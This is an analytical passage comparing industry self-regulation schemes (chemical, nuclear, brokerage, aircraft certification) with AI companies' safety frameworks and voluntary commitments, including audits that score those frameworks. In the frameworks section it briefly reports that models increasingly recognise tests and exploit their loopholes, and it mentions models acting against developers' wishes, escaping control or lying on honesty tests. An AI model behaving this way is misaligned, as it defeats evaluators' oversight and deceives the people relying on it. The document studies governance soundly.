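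Comparing members with non-members is difficult because firms chose whether to join. Those that joined might have found pollution hardest to cut, which would make the programme look worse than it was, or might have been going to cut it anyway, which would make it look better. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) partly addresses this by looking at the other plants each firm owned. If political pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades a company to join, its plant in Louisiana joins too. Nobody in New Jersey has any influence over pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme.

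The pair studied 3,278 plants with data from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of lost progress. The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found increases of 7–9% in a few versions of the analysis and no reliable effect in the others. The method also assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it cheaper for the same company to clean up another.

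The best evidence for the programme comes from accident data. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they found a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would have saved $180 million a year.

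The same programme could reduce accidents and increase pollution because companies have different incentives for each. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, similarly suggest that plants follow safety rules out of self-interest. They found no significant effect of membership on accidents between 1995 and 2010, so either the benefit was limited to the early years or other companies caught up.

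The programme's critics had long complained about the lack of outside checks. In 1992 a campaign group called 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these did not identify breaches of regulations. In 2002 it approved compulsory certification by outside auditors, starting in 2005.

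Certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after certification began and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. One likely reason is that auditors certified management systems, and a plant can keep good records and hold the required meetings while emitting as much as before. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, may have the same weakness.

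The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes favourable results. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 of their plants undergo outside audits. These figures cover only members, so they have the same problem as the industry's totals in the 1990s.

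### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the American nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at one company's plant could end the whole industry.

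INPO's main tool is inspection by people who run other nuclear plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described the inspections in its 2011 report. A team of about 20 spent two weeks at each site as part of a review lasting five or six weeks. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loans from the industry, and a third were visiting peers from other utilities. They studied how people worked as well as the equipment, and watched operators handle simulated emergencies.

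INPO then graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant the problems were serious enough to shut the plant down. At the dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants that got a 1, an honor a former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

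The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage at nuclear sites, charges less for plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and might lose its cover. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) notes that INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

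INPO is also backed by a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. They found the problems early, but pressure from the industry did not get the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix them before the NRC ordered a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO later condemned the company's plan to restart the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

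The industry's performance improved. According to INPO's 2007 report, the typical plant in the early 1980s ran at 63% of its capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant ran at above 91% and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level. But it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every utility belonged to it, which left no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was also tightening its rules after Three Mile Island.

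Nuclear operators also benefit directly from following INPO's advice. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, an INPO executive told E&E News (Camacho, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026). As with accidents at chemical plants, the company responsible bears much of the cost of poor performance.

But the public does not see the grades. In its contribution to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO argues that staff speak frankly because they know it will keep what they say private. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules, it must make sure that somebody tells the NRC. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an inspector that depends on the industry's money can be impartial, and said INPO and the NRC were not sceptical enough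 when they inspected some plants.

INPO's success may now be weakening the public regulation that supports it. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has justified plans for fewer inspections partly by citing the industry's own safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Yet new companies are hesitating to join INPO. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one was in INPO's supplier programme in April 2026. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. TerraPower, which was not in the pilot, became the first advanced-reactor company to join as an operating member, as its *CEO Statement* (2026) announced in July.

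### FINRA and the stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-run body that writes rules for its members, checks that they comply and can punish breaches. It took its present form in 2007, but its legal basis comes from a 1938 statute. More than 3,000 brokerage firms belong to it. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that dislikes the rules cannot leave and carry on trading.

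FINRA cannot normally make a significant rule on its own. Its staff and committees prepare a proposal, sometimes after asking for public comments, and its board, which has more public members than industry ones, votes on it. FINRA then files the proposal with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, which publishes it and invites public comments. The SEC must decide whether the rule is consistent with securities law. It generally has 45 days, which it can extend to 90, to approve the rule, reject it or begin a longer review. A longer review can take the total to 240 days. The SEC can also amend FINRA's existing rules itself.

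Enforcement usually begins with an inspection, a customer complaint or unusual trading data. FINRA can demand documents and testimony, and anyone who refuses risks a ban from the industry. Many cases settle. A FINRA hearing officer and two people with industry experience hear the rest. The losing side can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Penalties include fines, suspension and expulsion. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion usually puts a firm out of the business.

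FINRA imposed its largest penalty up to that time in June 2021, when it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. The failures included system outages and misleading information. In March 2025, FINRA fined two Robinhood companies another $26 million over failings that included weak controls against money laundering, and ordered one of them to pay customers $3.75 million. FINRA is clearly willing to punish a well-known member, but the record penalty did not end the group's violations.

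In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied brokers' disciplinary histories, which FINRA publishes. They found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct and about a third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found work in the industry within a year. The researchers could not say how much worse misconduct would have been without FINRA, because no comparable group of brokers exists outside it.

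Some critics think FINRA is too close to the firms that fund it. In 2009 a committee of its own board found that its examiners had missed chances to catch Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud despite years of warnings. Others object that a private body has so much power over people's livelihoods and is not subject to federal freedom of information law. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution probably barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with similar powers could face the same objection.

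### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do some of this work on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit of these employees. Boeing selected and paid them, while the FAA decided which tasks to delegate and whether to certify the aircraft. By the end of the 737 MAX's certification, Boeing's unit was responsible for most of the detailed plans showing how the design met the rules.

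The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was dangerously high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could activate it repeatedly. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development without ensuring that all the relevant FAA staff understood the change. It also got the FAA's agreement to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

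A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash.

In September 2020 the House of Representatives' transportation committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy as well as the FAA's weak oversight. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees deputised to represent the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. Deputised employees depended on Boeing for their careers,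 and in a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure.

Three weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more. In December 2020, it tightened oversight with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the Boeing employees who act on its behalf, and Boeing's managers may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must review novel, critical features before delegating decisions about them. The Act also protects whistleblowers.

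Congress kept delegation, presumably because the FAA still could not do all the certification work itself. In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual new MAX aircraft. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue them again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

### The four records compared

| Function | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA | Delegation at Boeing |
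|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a requirement | Management practices, with no set level of emissions | Demanding performance standards, beyond the legal minimum | Detailed, binding rules | Federal safety rules, with company staff judging much of the compliance |
| Independent checking | Self-assessment at first; outside certification from 2005 | Peers from other utilities, plus separate NRC inspections | FINRA's examiners, under SEC oversight | Weak: company employees acting for the FAA |
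| Consequences for breach | Expulsion possible, but nobody expelled in the first decade | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, and NRC action | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Strong on paper: the FAA can refuse certification or end delegation |
| Coverage of all relevant firms | Association members only, with about a third of plants | All operating nuclear utilities; start-ups uncertain | Nearly all brokers serving the public | All makers of airliners need certification |
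| Stability against unilateral change | No single firm can change the codes, but the association can | An industry board controls the standards; NRC rules remain | Significant changes need SEC approval | Boeing cannot change the rules |
| A say for those affected | Companies consult local communities | Little; grades are secret | Public board members and public comment | Public comment on FAA rules, but little say over a particular design |

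INPO and FINRA both have a public authority that can act when the industry body fails. In the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says that effective programmes judge compliance impartially, have a way to revise their rules and use outside pressure to discipline members. In the case of the 737 MAX, however, the FAA had all the legal power it needed, but it relied on Boeing for information and used that power too late. Outside auditors may also achieve little if they check procedures and not results, as happened with Responsible Care.

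Self-regulation could fail badly when no regulator was ready to act. The oil spill commission describes how American electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan for coal ash after political opposition had blocked regulation. The EPA stepped back, and in 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way, releasing more than a billion gallons of ash waste. The same year, the SEC ended a voluntary scheme that had left investment banks to assess their own risks, which its chairman called "fundamentally flawed".

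We can't tell from these cases which conditions are necessary or how much each one contributes. INPO had peer inspection, insurance pressure, a shared reputation and a strong regulator, so we don't know whether it would have succeeded with only three of them. Only the studies of Responsible Care compare members with similar firms outside the scheme. The cases are also all American, and they aren't a random sample. They are well known because something went dramatically right or wrong, while researchers rarely study codes that made little or no difference.

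With that caution, the AI industry shares some of INPO's advantages. The 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025 are fewer than INPO's 22 members, so their chief executives could also meet in one room. But running a nuclear plant requires a licence, whereas a new AI developer mainly needs money, chips and skilled people. Many utilities had little direct competition when they founded INPO, while AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. The oil spill commission worried that similar secrecy would make INPO's inspections hard to copy on drilling rigs. The main legal limit on self-regulatory organisations for AI is antitrust law, according to Gavoor's *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026).

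AI accidents are also harder to count. Every nuclear plant can record an emergency shutdown in the same way, and the operator loses money each time. AI companies have no equivalent way to count cases where a model deceives its user or helps a criminal, and the developer may never learn about them. AI companies share a reputation to some extent, since a disaster caused by one model could bring strict laws for all of them. But the chemical and nuclear industries built their schemes after disasters had made that threat real. INPO's trouble recruiting start-ups suggests that newcomers may feel the threat less.

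Of these conditions, governments could do most to supply a regulator in reserve. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models. In the United States, a 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system for frontier developers to let the government examine models before release. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) objects that accountability also requires standards and independent evaluation, though BBB runs self-regulation schemes and so has an interest in the argument. The US government has other powers, and on 12 June 2026 it took export-control action over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models. But it has no licensing system for frontier models, like the NRC's for nuclear plants, that would let it inspect every developer and respond to small failures before they became large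 ones.

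## What the company documents commit to: audits of the texts

People who want to judge an AI developer from outside mostly have to rely on its published documents, so researchers have put a lot of effort into studying the wording. They choose a set of documents and a list of criteria, then code the text by finding the passages relevant to each criterion and recording in a fixed form what the company promises. Some coders record only whether a document covers a topic, such as outside testing. Others grade the commitments, giving a promise to have outsiders test every model a higher mark than a statement that the company may seek outside advice.

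Auditing company documents measures what companies promise rather than what they do. A company could publish an excellent policy and ignore it, or test its models carefully and write almost nothing about the tests.

### Shared values, different practices

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena coded 84 documents from companies, governments and other organisations for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), the best-known study of ethics principles. They found 11 values, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

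The agreement didn't go much further than these headings. The documents differed over what each value meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. Under transparency, for example, some organisations wanted developers to publish source code, while others wanted an account of a system's limitations.

This invented example illustrates Mittelstadt's worry about the word "fairness." One hundred people from each of two ethnic groups apply for a loan. A model sorts them into high scorers, 80% of whom would repay, and low scorers, 30% of whom would. These rates are the same for both ethnic groups, but group A has more high scorers.

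| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers (number who would repay) | 60 (48) | 30 (24) |
| Low scorers (number who would repay) | 40 (12) | 70 (21) |
| Everyone who would repay | 60 | 45 |

One bank lends to every high scorer and to nobody else. It treats people with the same score alike, whatever their ethnicity. But among people who would repay, 80% of group A get a loan, compared with only 53% of group B.

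Another bank believes that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan in either group. It also lends to every high scorer, but adds 40 low scorers from group B, 12 of whom will repay. In group B, 36 of the 45 people who would repay now get a loan, which is 80%. However, low scorers in group A get no loans, while more than half of the people in group B with the same score get one.

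Both banks can honestly publish a principle of avoiding unfair bias, though each would say the other was breaking it. With this model, a bank can satisfy both ideas of fairness only by ignoring the scores, for instance by lending to everyone. An outsider couldn't use the principle to check either bank, because it doesn't specify which practice it requires.

### What the safety frameworks share

Frontier safety frameworks are more specific than ethics principles, but they also agree more on topics than on requirements. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and grew out of the Alignment Research Center, compares the frameworks of 12 developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

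All 12 frameworks include safeguards against misuse of a released model, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the document. Eleven cover protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven commit to testing models in a way that brings out their full abilities. The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

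Companies set different thresholds for these dangers. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from its model with the tools available in 2021. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks Meta has described. If a rival's chatbot already gave novices dangerous help that they could not have found in 2021, a new model that gave the same help would still cross OpenAI's threshold. It might not cross Meta's, because the help would not be unique to the new model.

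METR records whether an element is present, not how strong it is, so its counts can make the promises look firmer than they are. For example, it includes Google DeepMind among the eight developers with conditions for halting development, but the passage it quotes describes when Google DeepMind will consider a risk acceptable and proceed, such as when the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

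A threshold also depends on tests that can detect the ability it covers. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They also report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A framework can call for caution when a test is inconclusive, but this only works if the developer realises the test might be wrong.

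### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the documents of the same 12 developers, all of which had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework. Six other companies that made the promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not kept it, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made the promise nor published a framework. The grades therefore cover the companies that were more willing to publish one.

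The criteria came from a 2025 paper that adapted risk management practices for AI from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

Ideally, a company would connect these areas with measurable statements. For example, it might accept at most a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. It would then choose a test result that signals danger and a matching standard for its safeguards, such as fewer than 1% of jailbreaks succeeding, and explain why meeting that standard keeps the risk within the limit.

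The researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Commitments worded with "may" scored lower than those worded with "will". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all 780 scores. The group published its reasoning for each score, so readers can disagree with individual judgements.

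| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
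| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The median was 18%, and no developer reached 50% in any area. The frameworks did best where companies could borrow from ordinary corporate practice. Ten of the 12 developers scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Amazon devoted nearly three pages to security and named the encryption standards it uses. Anthropic got full marks for stating how often it would test its models, measured in both time and computing power.

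The developers scored lowest on looking for unknown kinds of risk. Nine scored 0%, and the other three scored no more than 10%. An early version of OpenAI's framework had included a dedicated effort to do this, so the idea was not new. Safeguards against loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it, had a median score of 6%.

No developer stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both severity and probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't specify how likely such harm must be before it considers the risk too great.

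A developer that matched the highest score any company received on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that better frameworks are feasible now. The developer would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, perhaps because banks and nuclear operators have already worked out how to do governance. It would score only 39% on risk analysis, where the necessary methods may not exist yet.

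The 54% figure may be optimistic, though. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that the researchers considered leaders in AI capabilities. A company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise a lot, because it doesn't expect to have to act on its promises soon.

### How much the scores can tell us

Three of the six researchers who did the grading had also co-written the paper that supplied the criteria. All six worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and their published reasoning makes favouritism easier to spot, but people from another organisation might have chosen different criteria or weights.

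Other ratings rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this audit, which covers only the frameworks and so rewards companies for what they write down. Meta described its threat scenarios in more detail, and Google DeepMind used more discretionary language.

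A high mark also doesn't mean that the promised practice is good. xAI's framework allows it to release a model that is dishonest in fewer than half of cases on a test called MASK. This rule is precise and an outsider could check it, but a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. The certification of chemical plants under Responsible Care had a similar weakness.

The audit also covers the policies at only one point in time. It graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, from 3.0 to 3.4.

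### Few independent checks and unexplained changes

Most of the frameworks give little power to anyone who might disagree with the company's leaders. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer responsible for these risks. Seven of the 12 developers scored 0% for internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference.

OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends what to do, and a board committee that can reverse decisions. But its leadership can decide without the advisory group and can accept whatever risk remains. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a report on its safeguards without checking whether the safeguards worked.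 G42 promised annual outside audits of its compliance and scored 90% on that criterion, the highest mark.

Outsiders also have trouble following changes to the frameworks. During the audit, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments, and Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Without a change log that gives reasons, a reader can't tell whether a company changed a rule because it was badly designed or because it was inconvenient. Anthropic, by contrast, published a long explanation when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

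External rules have begun to require such explanations. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must record how and why they changed their frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 still allows a large developer to weaken its framework, but the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

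Several developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor is less careful. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism. OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

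OpenAI may remove this clause. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because the old one no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The April 2025 framework, including this clause, still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used it to classify the Astra model as having critical cybersecurity abilities.

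Google DeepMind's version 3.0 has a similar provision, which lets the company judge its security measures adequate if they are at least as strong as those protecting comparable models. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent ones, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and argue for regulation to the US government.

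The reasoning behind these clauses has some merit. If criminals can get the same help from a careless company, a careful one may lose customers without protecting anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has also pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

But several companies can apply the same reasoning. Suppose three developers each block 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. Each of the three could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the fourth. If the fourth then withdrew its model, criminals could still choose among three models that block 60% of requests instead of the original 95%, and none of the three developers would want to be the first to raise its rate again.

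The case for these clauses is weaker for accidents than for misuse. A criminal who already has one unsafe model may gain little from another, but every model that might escape its developer's control is a separate danger. For example, four models might each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster under strong safeguards and a 3% chance under weak ones. If the chances are independent, strong safeguards on all four give a 3.9% chance of at least one disaster per year. When one developer weakens its safeguards, the chance rises to 5.9%. Each of the other three can then argue that doing the same would add only about 1.9 percentage points, but if all three do, the chance reaches 11.5%.

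OpenAI's condition about overall risk doesn't solve this problem if each company assesses only its own change. Someone would have to add up the changes across the industry, and no company's framework makes anyone responsible for that.

Some comparisons with competitors are harmless. G42 presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model does worse on relevant tests than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold. G42 uses the comparison to estimate how dangerous its own model is, and this does not lower the level of safety required.

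### Can flexible wording also support accountability?

Stelling and colleagues allow that flexible wording such as "may" and "as appropriate" can be reasonable when a framework is meant to help a company learn how to manage risks that nobody has managed before. Rigid commitments might tie the company to the wrong tests. The researchers think current frameworks are better suited to this kind of internal learning than to letting outsiders hold companies responsible.

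Outsiders can hold a company to a commitment only if they can tell when the company has broken it. Microsoft has promised an initial assessment of the models its framework covers at least every six months, which anyone who can see the test dates can check. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if it decides that leaving the system running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. xAI couldn't break this commitment, because the word "may" allows it either to shut the system down or to leave it running.

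Many important promises fall between these two. Amazon has promised not to release a model that crosses a critical threshold if its safeguards cannot "appropriately mitigate the risks". The promise is firm, but Amazon decides what counts as appropriate. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's safeguards against misuse, calling it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

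Laws contain vague words too, such as "appropriate" in the AI Act and "reasonable care" in negligence cases. They can still constrain a company because a regulator or judge has the final say on what they mean. Flexible frameworks could work in the same way if an outside auditor saw the company's evidence and judged whether its safeguards were good enough. Stelling and colleagues accept that outside audits can provide accountability even without firm public commitments, and gave credit for such audits on some criteria. But an audit limited to procedure, like the one Anthropic promised, would leave the company to judge whether its own safeguards were good enough.

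More precise wording would help, but it also increases companies' legal risk. If a large developer violates its own framework, California can fine it up to $1 million. A company can reduce that risk by promising less, unless the law also sets a minimum for what the framework must contain.

Vague wording can make it harder for a company to learn whether its thresholds are right. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration. Version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. The company could have compared the earlier figure with what happened and found out whether it had set the threshold too high or too low. That comparison is much harder to make with the new wording.

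## Whether companies keep their promises: checks on conduct

Checks on conduct also rely mostly on what companies publish, because companies test their models, secure them and decide on releases privately. But here researchers look for signs of action, such as test results or a working reward programme for people who report flaws.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but nobody had the job of monitoring compliance.

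Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, carried out the first comprehensive check. They used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what the 16 companies had published about their own conduct up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team of four settled the rest.

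One indicator covers the companies' promise to involve independent experts in red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. To earn the point, a company had to describe an organised exercise by outsiders, including what they did. OpenAI earned it for its Red Teaming Network, a group of outside experts. Adobe works with outside security researchers and pays people who report flaws, but Wang and colleagues did not consider this an organised exercise and gave the company zero. Amazon reports using external red teams, as the researchers note under another indicator, but it also got zero because merely mentioning them was not enough.

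The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Publishing reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing safety information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
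| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

Companies did well where keeping a promise also helped them sell a product. For example, all 16 described what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had a lasting arrangement for sharing non-public safety information with the US government.

The score for labelling is high partly because half of the companies had no models that produced audio or images and got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. Automatic points also raised some companies' totals. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way, and without those four indicators it would have scored 77% instead of 80%. Nvidia would have dropped from 50% to 42%.

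Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, and none got full marks. One of the eleven was Palantir, which sells AI software but does not, as far as the researchers know, develop frontier models. Wang and colleagues also report a higher average of 23% for this commitment, which gives Palantir automatic credit. Results from only 16 companies can be quite sensitive to such choices.

### Why silence counts as failure

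A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof of what they did. Wang and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that the promises were public and that companies can raise their own scores by publishing more. The commitments were also meant partly to win public trust, which is difficult if nobody can check whether companies keep them.

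Even so, the rule may understate what companies do. A company might keep quiet about an excellent programme for catching employees who try to steal model weights, so that thieves cannot plan around it. It may also lack the authority to disclose information it has shared with a government. If the companies had done half of the things for which they received no credit, the true average would be 76%. But secrecy doesn't fully excuse the low scores on model weights, because at least one company had published enough to earn the point on each of the three indicators.

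The scoring was also generous in giving credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also could not tell whether a company had acted because of its promise or would have done the same without it.

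Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, scored an average of 74%, against 41% for the other companies. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. This doesn't prove that joining an industry body makes companies keep their promises, because companies chose whether to join and when to sign, and those that already had large safety teams may have been the keenest to join and to sign early. The same problem complicated the studies of Responsible Care, though the companies that joined it were dirtier than average.

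The two groups are also almost identical. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Forum, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, so the study cannot separate the effect of signing early from that of membership. Part of the members' lead also comes from the scoring itself. Forum membership satisfied two of the 30 indicators, both about sharing information with other companies, and these were worth almost seven percentage points.

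### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company would say which risks it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below those thresholds. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The companies agreed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. More companies signed later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the last additions on 7 February, three days before the Paris summit.

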